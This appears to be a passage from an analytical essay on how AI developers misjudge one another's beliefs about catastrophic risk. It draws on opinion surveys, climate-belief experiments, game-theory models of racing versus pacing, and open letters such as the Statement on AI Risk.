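### People also miss each other's enthusiasm

The evidence so far suggests that people are more likely to hide optimism about AI than worry. In the NLP survey, 87% of researchers expected their field to do good, but their average guess of how many colleagues would agree was 71%, which was 16 points too low. They did not underestimate how many of their colleagues feared a catastrophe.

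*Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), published in the *Journal of Applied Social Psychology*, reports the same kind of error in an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with about 250 people each. Participants consistently underestimated how positive other people's attitudes to AI were, and this made them less willing to adopt AI themselves. The effects were medium-sized. Perceived risk explained part of the effect, possibly because people who think everyone else is wary of a product suspect there is a good reason.

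These studies measured intentions, not behavior, and liking AI tools is different from believing that AI won't cause a catastrophe. People could underestimate both how many others enjoy using a chatbot and how many others fear for humanity. In Quinnipiac's September poll, most Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so the tendency to guess towards the middle would be enough to make people underestimate how common that concern is.

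The direction of the error probably depends on how common a view is. If most people in a group are worried, as in that poll, a survey might well find more worry than they expect. People may guess the worried share about right, or even too high, when it is small, as it was among NLP researchers in 2022. A claim that a particular group is secretly worried therefore needs data on that group.

### Guesses nobody has collected

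For the groups that matter most to coordination, there is no such data. Nobody appears to have measured any of the following:

- what the public thinks AI experts believe about catastrophic risk
- what officials think voters believe about it
- what people at one frontier developer think people at a rival believe about it

Polling the public would be a cheap way to start. A pollster could describe AI Impacts' 2023 survey and ask people to guess what share of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. The actual share was 47%, so a guess of 5% or 95% would show that someone greatly misjudges how common this concern was among the researchers surveyed.

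Officials would be harder to recruit, but their guesses about voters' opinions would be just as easy to score. A researcher could show legislators' staff the exact wording of a recent poll and ask what share of voters chose each answer.

Guesses about what people at rival developers believe can't yet be checked, because there is no representative survey of frontier developers' staff. A single anonymous survey across several companies could ask staff both what they believe and what they think staff at the other companies believe. This would work less well for chief executives, because there are so few of them that their answers would be hard to keep anonymous.

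Experts on a Forecasting Research Institute panel made guesses about their own panel. These guesses are close to a measure of what people think others believe about AI risk, but they concern the speed of AI progress rather than its danger, and nobody can score them before 2030.

### Climate beliefs in the United States and China

Climate change is the best-studied comparison. Mildenberger and Tingley (2017), in *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs*, surveyed 1,815 Americans in 2014 and 1,659 people in China in 2015. In both countries, people underestimated how many others in their country thought global warming was happening. In the United States, even people who thought it was happening guessed too low.

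People in both countries also showed the false consensus effect: their guesses about what others believed leaned toward their own view. Both errors appear in answers to a question about the 2014 climate agreement between the two governments. In 2015, 64% of Americans expected their own country to keep its side of the agreement. Those who expected this guessed that 59% of Americans did, and those who didn't guessed 40%, so both groups guessed too low.

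Mildenberger and Tingley also asked people in China and the United States about each other's beliefs. Americans recruited through an online job site guessed that fewer people in China than in the United States thought global warming was happening. In the surveys, 98% of Chinese respondents thought so, compared with 75% of Americans. The Americans had the order wrong even allowing for the questionnaires, which exaggerate the difference. About a tenth of Americans answered "don't know", which counted as disagreeing, and the Chinese version didn't offer that answer.

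In August 2016, about a hundred congressional staffers estimated how many Americans wanted the government to regulate carbon dioxide as a pollutant. On average they guessed too low, whether or not they supported regulation themselves, even though their employers' re-election can depend on judging voters' views correctly. This is the closest available evidence on what officials might think voters believe about AI. It suggests that officials can be wrong about public opinion even on a subject pollsters have covered for decades, but it doesn't show whether they would guess too high or too low about AI.

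People were better at guessing each other's reasons. Mildenberger and Tingley asked Americans to write down what someone would say to explain why climate change is, or is not, happening. Believers and sceptics came up with much the same explanations. Each group knew the other's arguments and misjudged only its size.

People seem to be even worse at guessing how many others would give money to help address climate change. Worldwide, 69% of people say they would give 1% of their income, but people think that only 43% would, according to Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*. The gap averages almost 29 points across 125 countries when each country counts equally.

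That gap matters more for cooperation than a gap in beliefs about the climate, because people are more likely to contribute when they expect others to. It is also less certain, because the 69% told an interviewer they would contribute but didn't have to pay. If a third of them would refuse to pay, only 46% would contribute, and the average guess of 43% would be nearly right. The same problem would arise in a survey that asked staff at AI companies whether they would support a slowdown if rivals joined.

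Powdthavee and Geiger tested whether language models could replace such surveys. Anthropic's model Claude predicted each country's average guess to within about five points, roughly as well as ordinary statistical models. The researchers could check these predictions against a survey of about 130,000 people. There is no such data on what officials think voters believe about AI, so if a model predicted that, nobody could tell whether the prediction was accurate.

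### Telling people the true figure

The obvious way to correct people's mistakes about each other's beliefs is to tell them what others believe. In 2015 Mildenberger and Tingley told a random part of their American sample that 98% of people in China believed global warming was happening. Support for the climate agreement between the two countries was 0.35 points higher in this group than among the others, on a scale from 0 to 10.

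The effect is small, but the experiment is unusually relevant to AI because it concerns an agreement between two rivals and what one side thinks the other believes. Mildenberger and Tingley attribute nearly 40% of the effect to a change in participants' estimates of how many Chinese citizens expected their government to comply. But they put that part at 0.09, which is only about 26% of the total effect of 0.35. They may have calculated the share from a model that gave a smaller total effect. The rest of the effect could have other causes. For example, some participants may have taken near-universal belief in global warming in China as evidence that it is real.

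*What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that had less success. The researchers surveyed 3,653 people in eleven countries in the autumn of 2022 and asked them to guess how many people in their country thought human activity was mainly or partly responsible for climate change. In every country, the average guess was below the share found in a 2020 YouGov poll, with gaps from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil.

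Half of the participants then saw their country's true figure next to their own guess, while the other half saw only their guess. Geiger and colleagues compared the two groups on six questions, counting only people who themselves believed in human-caused climate change.

| Question | Effect of seeing the true figure | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to voice an opinion on climate change to strangers | +0.05 standard deviations | −0.02 to 0.11 (90%) |
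| Willing to change one's own lifestyle | −0.01 | −0.10 to 0.08 (95%) |
| Wants the government to make climate change a priority | −0.01 | −0.09 to 0.08 (95%) |
| Thinks the country's citizens can jointly prevent the harm | −0.02 | −0.10 to 0.07 (95%) |
| Guess at how many others would change their lifestyle | +1.5 points | Not significant (p = 0.077) |
| Guess at how many others want the government to act | +1.4 points | Not significant (p = 0.092) |

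Only willingness to speak up seems to have risen, but the effect of 0.05 standard deviations is tiny and its interval includes zero. If one person were picked at random from each half, the person who had seen the true figure would be more willing about 51% of the time. Geiger and colleagues argue that even a small effect could grow, because each person who speaks up shows others that the view is common. That is possible, but their experiment was not designed to follow people over time. There is strong evidence that the figure made no difference to lifestyle changes, government action or the belief that citizens can prevent the harm together.

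Participants may not have believed the figure. Geiger and colleagues tested this with 219 people in Brazil, where the true figure was 88%. People who were shown it later guessed 73% on average, compared with 64% among those who weren't. After adjusting for earlier guesses, the difference was 10.8 points. So seeing the figure changed people's estimates, at least in Brazil, but moved them less than halfway to the truth. Neither this study nor Mildenberger and Tingley's recorded whether anyone later acted differently.

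One likely reason for the weak results is that participants had little to learn. In every country the average guess was between 62% and 74%, so most people presumably already knew they were in the majority. In three of the eleven countries, fewer than half of participants guessed too low, which is hardly pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense. A Brazilian who guessed that 67% of her compatriots agreed with her, and then learns that 88% do, has learned much less than someone who thought she was alone.

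Geiger and colleagues suggest two other reasons. First, knowing that other people believe in climate change doesn't show that they will act on it, so figures on what others do might have more effect. Second, many earlier experiments used made-up figures, which may have been more encouraging than the real ones. Geiger and colleagues also cite a study in 63 countries in which a message about public agreement that climate change is an emergency had no effect on other climate outcomes.

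Powdthavee and Geiger call the evidence on such corrections mixed and say they tend to work best where the gap is large. That would help explain why Americans responded to news about China, since most of them had little chance to observe opinions there. Corrections might also work among AI developers, since people at rival companies may know less about each other than neighbours do. But nobody has measured the gap among AI developers or tried to close it.

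### How AI differs from climate change

The biggest difference is that climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet, while AI researchers disagree about the risk of a catastrophe. When Geiger and colleagues told people that most of their compatriots believed in human-caused climate change, the majority view they reported was also the scientists' view. Telling people that most Americans fear AI might still correct a mistake about other Americans, but without similar agreement among researchers, it wouldn't show that the fear is justified.

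The lack of agreement also rules out a method that has had some success on climate change, telling people how many scientists agree. Several studies have found that such messages make people more worried about the climate and more supportive of public action. An honest message about AI would have to say that experts are deeply divided. Some readers might decide that precautions are justified because so many experts take the danger seriously, but others might decide that nobody knows and carry on as before.

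The right figure to report is also less clear. Even for climate change, whether people overestimate or underestimate others' belief can depend on the category. People in China overestimated by 17 points how many of their compatriots thought human activity was mainly responsible, and underestimated by 29 points how many thought it was partly responsible. With AI the choice is wider, because the polls of autumn 2026 gave very different figures for different questions. A campaigner who wants to show that worry is common can cite one poll as the truth, and her opponent can cite another.

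Correcting people's guesses could even discourage those who learn they are in a minority from speaking. Geiger and colleagues note this risk, and they tested their message only on people in the majority. If an NLP researcher in 2022 thought a catastrophe was plausible and believed that 70% of her colleagues agreed, learning that the true figure was 36% might have persuaded her to keep quiet.

Finally, climate surveys measure what large populations believe, but a handful of companies make the decisions about the most capable AI systems. An average over thousands of people is little help in predicting what one chief executive thinks another believes. People who answer a climate poll also have little reason to mislead each other, whereas a company may want its rivals to think it will never slow down.

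## Why a developer's choice depends on what it thinks its rivals believe

Suppose a survey found that the heads of two rival companies misjudge each other's fears about AI. Whether correcting the mistake would slow either company down depends on what each stands to gain and lose. A small invented example shows the exact conditions.

Clara and David each run a frontier developer, and each has to choose between pacing and racing without knowing the other's choice. Their results are measured in points, which stand for whatever they care about, such as profit or their company's survival. If both pace, each gets 3 points. If only one races, that company gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing by either company could also cause a catastrophe in which both lose 20 points. So if either company races, Clara subtracts 20p from her result, where p is her own probability that racing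 causes a catastrophe, and David does the same using his own probability.

| What happens | Clara's points before the risk | With p = 5% | With p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Clara races, David paces | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Clara paces, David races | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | −2 |

Let q be Clara's probability that David paces. Racing earns her 2 extra points whatever he does: 5 instead of 3 if he paces, and 2 instead of 0 if he races. Pacing removes the danger only if he paces too, so on average it saves her q × 20p points. Pacing is therefore better when q × 20p is more than 2, which means q × p is more than 0.1.

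### When a rival's beliefs matter

If Clara puts p at 5%, q times p can't exceed 0.05, so she races even if she is certain that David will pace, and learning more about his fears wouldn't change her choice. If David thinks the same, both race and get 1 point each, although both would prefer to pace together and get 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

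If both put p at 20%, Clara now does better by pacing if she thinks David is more than 50% likely to pace, and the same is true for David. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. Suppose each puts q, the chance that the other will pace, at 40%. Racing then gives an expected −0.8 points and pacing gives −1.2, so both race and get −2 points each, instead of the 3 each would get if both paced.

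Clara's 40% estimate that David will pace might come from two guesses. She thinks there is a 50% chance that he is as worried as she is, and an 80% chance that he paces if he is. She is sure that he races if he isn't. If she learns that he is worried, her estimate, q, rises from 40% to 80% and she paces. But a worried David will still race if he thinks that she is probably unconcerned, so he also has to learn that she is worried.

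Even if it were common knowledge that Clara and David both put p at 20%, they might still race. If Clara expects David to race, she expects to lose 2 points by racing and 4 by pacing, so she races. The same is true for David. Joint racing remains stable because neither can do better by switching alone. Knowing that they share the worry makes joint pacing possible, but each must also expect the other to pace.

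Learning what a rival really believes can also discourage a developer from pacing. Suppose Clara puts p at 20% and David puts it at 5%, but she thinks he is worried, so she sets q at 60%. She paces and he races. If she then finds out what he really thinks, she races as well. This doesn't change the danger, because in this example one racer is as dangerous as two.

David's beliefs matter to Clara largely because of that assumption. Suppose instead that each company that races adds its own separate risk, which takes 10p points from everyone. Racing then gains Clara 2 points and loses her 10p whatever David does, so she should pace if p is above 20% and race if it is below, whatever he believes. Which assumption is more accurate depends on the type of catastrophe. If the danger is that somebody builds a system that escapes human control, one company can be enough to cause it. If the danger is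 a series of accidents with each company's own products, the risks add up, and a worried company has reason to be careful whatever its rivals do.

The cutoffs come from made-up payoffs, so they can't be compared with survey answers. Many AI researchers answer 5%, but that doesn't mean they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

### When both know, and both still race

In the assurance game, Clara and David can fail to pace even when both know that the danger is high and each knows a great deal about what the other knows. Rubinstein (1989) showed this in *The Electronic Mail Game*.

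His argument works like this with Clara and David's payoffs. The danger is either low (p = 5%) or high (p = 20%), with a 51% chance that it is low. Only Clara's engineers can tell which it is. Clara and David can't talk, but if the danger is high, Clara's computer sends a message to David's. His computer automatically confirms that the message arrived, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, so the exchange eventually stops. Clara and David can each see how many messages their own computer has sent.

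1. If the danger is low, Clara races, because at 5% racing is better whatever David does.
2. If David gets no message, the danger is about 99% likely to be low. (Otherwise it is high and Clara's message got lost.) He races.
3. Now the danger is high, Clara's computer has sent its first message, and no confirmation has come back. Either her message got lost or David's confirmation did. The first is slightly more likely, because a confirmation can get lost only if the message arrived. If her message got lost, David races, as in step 2. So she thinks he is less than 50% likely to pace, and she races.
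4. David has received the message and his computer has confirmed it, but he hears nothing more. It is slightly more likely that his confirmation got lost than that Clara's next message did. If it got lost, she is in the position of step 3 and races. So he races too.
5. The same reasoning applies after every further message.

After a hundred messages, each developer knows that the danger is high, knows that the other knows, and so on for many more levels, yet both race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* sets out the same steps for two friends who want to meet at a restaurant.

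Few real people would behave like this. The argument requires each of them to be certain that the other follows the same reasoning through every step, and it also depends on the payoffs. If the high danger were 50% rather than 20%, Clara would need only a 20% chance that David paces. In step 3 she could think it nearly 50% likely that he had received her message, which would be enough, so the chain would never start.

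Coordination also depends on how developers learn of the danger. In Rubinstein's game, one side learns the facts first and tells the other. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) instead has a mediator inform both sides, and finds that they can then coordinate on mutual knowledge alone, provided that messages rarely fail. Suppose an outside laboratory tests the technology and writes to Clara and David at the same time whenever the danger is high. If 1% of its letters are lost, whoever receives one can be 99% sure that the other has one too, far above the 50% they need. A single report sent to every developer at once could therefore help them coordinate more than a long exchange of private assurances would.

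Some philosophers doubt that people ever have common knowledge in the strict sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harvey Lederman argues that nobody can be sure exactly how things look to anyone else, and that this small uncertainty grows with each level of beliefs about others' beliefs until no common knowledge remains. He concludes that people must be coordinating without it. If he is right, Clara and David need only be confident enough in each other, which the condition on q already requires.

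### Butchers and bakers

Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and colleagues tested how ordinary people handle such situations in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014). They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants played butchers and bakers. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit if the butcher made hot dogs. The butcher would make them only if the price was high enough.

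The researchers varied how the players heard about the price. With private knowledge, a messenger told the baker, who did not know what the butcher knew. With shared knowledge, the messenger told both, and one of them knew that the other had been told or, in a further version, also knew that the other knew they had both been told. With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

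Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) quotes Thomas as saying that about 15% of people tried to cooperate with private knowledge, 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, which covers a talk by Pinker, gives a similar rise, from about 10% to just under half to about 90%.

Cooperation succeeds only if both partners attempt it, so the relative differences are larger for pairs than for individuals. If partners decide independently at the rates Thomas gives, both cooperate about 2% of the time with private knowledge, 25% with shared knowledge and 72% with common knowledge. Shared knowledge therefore makes cooperation much more likely than private knowledge does, although three out of four pairs would still fail. This suggests that Rubinstein's players are too pessimistic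 to describe real people.

These experiments tested only an assurance game, in which a butcher who knows that the baker is making buns has no reason to let her down. Thomas called the task "a knowledge problem rather than a motivation problem". The results don't show that a loudspeaker announcement would help people in a prisoner's dilemma. The players also knew their payoffs, whereas developers would be guessing how large the danger is.

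De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) found in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* that people are fairly good at recognising a public event. Participants read stories in which, for example, two neighbours saw a car crash. When the two had watched it together, participants judged 63% of the time that beliefs about each other's beliefs were justified to any depth. When one neighbour had heard about the crash from a roommate, who added that the other had seen it, participants still wrongly gave this answer 23% of the time. A chief executive could make the same mistake. If she heard privately that a rival was worried, she might feel that they both knew each other's views, and slow down while the rival still had no idea what she thought.

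### More than two developers

With more developers, each one has to trust more rivals. Suppose there are five, and the danger goes away only if all five pace. If each is independently 80% likely to pace, the chance that all five do is about 33%.

Each of the five developers also has to consider what the other four will do. If Clara believes that each of them is 80% likely to pace, the chance that all four do is 41%. With p at 20% and the same payoffs as before, she needs that chance to be above 50%, so she races, even though she thinks each rival will probably pace. With three rivals the chance would be 51%, and she would just barely choose to pace. With four, she would have to think each was more than 84% likely to pace. And if the others reason as she does, her 80% estimate was too high.

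The calculation assumes that the developers decide independently. If an event frightened them all or a government pressured them all at the same time, their decisions would be correlated, and the chance of joint pacing could be much closer to 80%.

The developers may also disagree about the danger. Suppose the five put p at 2%, 5%, 15%, 25% and 40%, an average of about 17%. If all five had said 17%, they could pace together, provided they trusted each other enough. With these estimates, though, the two least worried developers race whatever the others do. If the other three know this, they have nothing to gain by pacing, so even the developer at 40% races. The average is a poor guide to what the group will do because the least worried member can decide the outcome for everyone.

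Partial agreements are sometimes possible, since three companies that slow down may reduce the danger somewhat even if two others don't. Then it matters who talks to whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Michael Chwe about people deciding whether to join a revolt, which applies equally well to companies deciding whether to slow down. In a version with four companies, each is willing to slow down if at least three of the four do, counting itself. Each talks privately to two of the others in a ring: A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A.

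Company A knows that B and D are willing, which makes three including itself. But B doesn't talk to D, so if C has told B that it will never pace, B knows of only two willing companies, itself and A, and won't take the risk. A doesn't know what C told B, so it can't rely on B. Every company is in the same position, so none paces, even though all four are willing and each knows that two others are.

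Now suppose that A, B and C all talk to each other and D talks only to C, which still makes four conversations. A, B and C each know that three companies are willing and that the other two know this too, so they can pace without D. One meeting of three companies therefore does more to create common knowledge than a ring of four private conversations.

### The most optimistic developer

Besides profit and rivalry, the unilateralist's curse can lead one developer to go ahead when the others hold back. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described and named it in a 2016 paper. It arises when several people share a goal, any one of them can take an action that affects everybody, and each has to judge for herself whether the action would do good.

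Suppose five laboratories have each built a similar system, and each would release it only if it believed the benefits to humanity exceeded the harm. In fact the harm is greater. Each laboratory studies the question carefully and has an 80% chance of reaching the right answer. The chance that at least one gets it wrong and releases the system is 67%, and with ten laboratories it rises to 89%. This can happen even if no laboratory is greedy or careless, because one that is too optimistic is enough for a release.

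The three philosophers recommend that people in this position give some weight to what the others would do rather than act on their own judgement alone. If the five laboratories agreed to follow the majority, they would release the system by mistake only when at least three of them were wrong, which would happen about 6% of the time. The improvement would be smaller if they tended to make the same mistakes, for instance because they all relied on the same test. A majority can also hold back a system that would have done good.

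Rivals' beliefs can also change a developer's own estimate of the danger. When Clara learns that four other developers have examined a system and judged it too dangerous, she has more reason to expect them to pace, which raises q. She also has evidence that the system is dangerous, which should raise p. She may ignore that evidence if, like many of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, she attributes other people's worries to ignorance.

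### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which developers can act less safely when they know more about one another.

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety precautions between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds another team's success. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

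For two teams with an enmity of 1, and capabilities that can fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% |
| Everybody's | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about its position gains too little from cutting precautions to make it worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak cuts them to catch up, and a leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts them to stay ahead. The teams are therefore always safest when they know nothing, though full information can become safer than private information when enmity is lower and skill matters less.

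The model supports a warning only against openness about capabilities, though it is sometimes read as a warning against openness in general. In the model, all the teams agree on how dangerous it is to skip precautions, so it can't show what happens when one team learns that another is more worried than it thought. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and note that secrecy can get in the way.

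Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different conclusion about openness. In their model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the leading company's technology is ahead of safety research, a disaster can strike at any time and end both companies' profits. The risk can grow as the technology gets further ahead.

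The outcome depends on where this risk falls relative to two cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, the companies can't sustain joint pacing, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Between the two, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither company gains by changing course alone, as in the assurance game. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but all-out racing is not. Clara and David's game has no such region, because a company that paces alone in that game gets no safety for its sacrifice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the leading company, so a leader that slows down makes itself safer until its rival catches up.

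In one example from the middle region, a company with a small lead faces a rival that always races. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up and then races again, it earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. But if the rival would also slow down once it caught up, the leader's initial slowdown leads to lasting safety. The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do next. The gap between the two cutoffs also widens as each company's progress does more damage to the other's profits, so expectations about a rival matter over a wider range of risks when competition is fierce.

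Fudenberg and Koh then let companies hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them. This makes cooperation harder, because a company that breaks an agreement can build a bigger lead before anyone notices. At intermediate risks, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Hiding capabilities made the teams safer in the 2013 model because they choose once and can't respond to each other, so knowing a rival's position only tells them how much they need to cut back on safety. In the newer model, companies can watch each other and retaliate, and the threat of retaliation keeps them to a slower pace. Frontier developers release models every few months and follow each other closely, so the newer model seems closer to their situation.

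Neither model includes disagreement about the danger. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) comes somewhat closer by letting each company fear that the other is irrational and will never stop. One company can stop first and hope the other follows, or both can stop on an agreed date. An agreed date tempts each company to "wait and verify", continuing until it learns that its rival has stopped. Better monitoring makes stopping first less risky, because a rational rival sees the stop and follows sooner. But it also reduces what a company loses by waiting, which makes the agreed date harder to keep.

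### Beliefs or incentives

People who have thought about these games disagree over how much changing what developers believe would help, compared with changing what they stand to gain.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield want to do both. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) they name five conditions that favour cooperation, and each corresponds to part of Clara's game. "High trust" is her q. "Shared upside" is the 3 points for pacing together, and "shared downside" is what both companies lose if they both race. "Low exposure" means that a company loses little by pacing alone, and "low advantage" means that it gains little by racing alone.

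Small changes in the payoffs can make up for a lack of trust. Suppose customers or governments reward careful companies, so that Clara would get 1 point instead of 0 (before the risk) if she paced alone. With p at 20%, she would need only a 33% chance that David paces, instead of 50%. If the same were true for David and they both set q at 40%, they would both pace without learning anything about each other. A penalty of more than 2 points for racing would make pacing the better choice even for a developer who sees no danger.

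But Askell, Brundage and Hadfield think mistaken beliefs are part of the obstacle. They want to correct the idea that safety risks can be ignored, the preoccupation with relative gains, and the tendency to overestimate how much developers' interests conflict. They also recommend making it common knowledge that developers understand what they stand to gain by acting responsibly together and to lose by not doing so.

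In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Katja Grace of AI Impacts questions whether coordination is as hard as people assume. She points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk, and that they are also unusually powerful, rich and clever. She asks whether a mutual pause would really fail to happen if the four talked and decided they wanted one. She thinks they could probably win over the other people they need and work out how to verify a pause. Those people include China's leader, and she asks what exactly stops anyone from approaching him.

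Her post consists mostly of questions, and the phrase "decided that they wanted to" skips the hardest step. Four people who each say that the risk is huge may still disagree about whether it is huge enough to give up a lead. But if they are in an assurance game, she is right that the problem should be fairly easy to solve. Rubinstein's players fail to coordinate because they can communicate only through unreliable messages. The obvious remedy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes about its own version of the story, is to talk face to face, which four chief executives can do.

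The opposing view is that profit, rivalry with China and promises nobody can check would defeat an agreement even if everyone involved were worried. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, written in the summer of 2026, calls the situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone might be safer if all slowed down together, but a company or country that slows alone risks losing. Both points are also true of an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would also prefer to race even if it knew that all the others were slowing down, and Axios gives no evidence for that.

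The prospect of profit could lead a company to race even if it sincerely fears a catastrophe. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. In Clara's game, raising the reward for racing alone from 5 points to 8 creates a prisoner's dilemma even with p at 20%, because racing alone then gives her 4 points after the risk, while pacing together gives 3. A company that expects the winner to dominate the world economy could be in this position. If so, telling it about its rivals' fears would not change its choice.

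An American government might want to beat China, which has the same effect as a bigger prize, or it might mainly fear being left behind. To see the effect of that fear, suppose a country that paces while the other races loses another 6 points. With p at 20%, it should now pace only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will. Two governments that distrust each other would find it hard to be that sure, but they would still be in an assurance game, in which each would rather pace together than race alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that this kind of fear could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI, if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable.

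Racing can also cause the threat it is meant to guard against. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that racing is in a country's interest whatever its opponent does. It argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. Clara and David choose without seeing each other's choice, so her choice can't affect his. But a country that announces a crash programme makes its opponent less likely to hold back, and should weigh that against the benefits of racing.

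David's promise to pace is hard to trust because he wants Clara to pace whatever he does himself. With p at 20%, if he races, he gets 1 point when she paces and −2 when she races too. He might therefore promise to pace just to get her to slow down. But if he is worried and thinks she believes him, he does better by keeping his word, because pacing together gives him 3 points and racing alone gives him 1. An unworried David, with p at 5%, would get 4 points by breaking it. A worried rival's promise may therefore have some value even if nobody can check it, but Clara can't tell from the promise alone which kind of David is making it, because both would say the same thing. Whether worried developers can reach an agreement without verifiable promises therefore depends partly on whether they can recognise one another.

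Some experimental evidence suggests that fear of the danger matters less than these games assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk for the person who chose it, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The data did not support the preregistered hypothesis comparing these risk levels. The researchers concluded that falling behind drove people to choose the unsafe option.

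If chief executives behave like these participants, one who is worried but losing may race anyway. But the experiment leaves out shared danger, which is what makes rivals' beliefs important. Each participant's unsafe choices endangered only that participant, so nobody had to consider whether being careful alone was pointless.

No one seems to have built an experiment or model that addresses the dispute directly, in which players face a shared danger, disagree about its size, and have different amounts of information about each other's estimates. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, comes close to proposing one. It conjectures that whether a moratorium is rational would be affected by what each side believes about the harm from a misaligned system and what it can learn about the other side's beliefs,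 but it leaves the question to future work.

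## How letters, resignations and public statements reveal beliefs

Worried people at rival companies can learn about one another only if somebody speaks up. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people would wait too long to speak up. He thought there was "no fire alarm" for advanced AI, meaning that no future event would make it respectable to act on the danger.

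### Smoke and fire alarms

Yudkowsky's argument starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. When three real participants sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky explains this as pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone acts calm to avoid looking panicky.

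He thinks a fire alarm works mainly by letting people leave without embarrassment. It is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too. He expects nothing similar for AI, and concludes that people waiting for a clear signal will wait until it is too late.

Grace (2021) tentatively accepts that embarrassment makes people less cautious, but doubts that fire alarms solve this. In a filmed rerun of the smoke-filled room experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even when an alarm rang. Grace also argues that if people sometimes ignore alarms, someone who hears one can't be sure what the others think, so the alarm doesn't make it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable. It may still help more modestly, by giving nervous people a reason for caution that doesn't depend on their own judgement.

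Her evidence that people ignore alarms is a handful of videos, tweets and anecdotes, which don't show how often it happens. But her main point is that groups come to act without an alarm as evidence builds up, discussion spreads, and a few people risk embarrassment early, making it easier for others to speak up. If she is right, a letter with a few signatures can be useful even if it changes nothing immediately.

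### What makes a statement informative

An executive reading a letter in which a rival company's staff say they are worried about AI first needs evidence that the signers are real, either their names or confirmation from an organiser who has checked where they work. She learns more if the signers risked something by signing, because unworried people will also sign a letter that pleases their boss. If the letter is to help companies act together, the other companies have to see it too, and know that she has seen it. The wording also has to be specific enough that everyone who signed agreed to the same thing.

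It is hard for a public letter to do well on all four, because printing names deters people who fear for their jobs, and specific wording deters people who agree with only part of the letter.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One of its stated aims was "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take such risks seriously. The signers were named, and they included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. But signing committed them to nothing, and someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign as easily as someone who puts it at 50%.

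From 2023, these three men could see one another's names on a public warning about extinction, and their companies went on competing for three years. They can't have kept competing because each thought he alone took the danger seriously. But each could still have misjudged how worried the others were or what they would give up.

The "right to warn" letter of 2024 was much riskier to sign. According to The Hill, its 13 signers were current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and six of them stayed anonymous. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to support a culture of open criticism. Some wrote that they feared retaliation. The letter is good evidence that a few insiders felt unable to speak, but we can't infer from 13 people what thousands of their colleagues believed. It was also about the right to voice concerns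 rather than the size of the danger.

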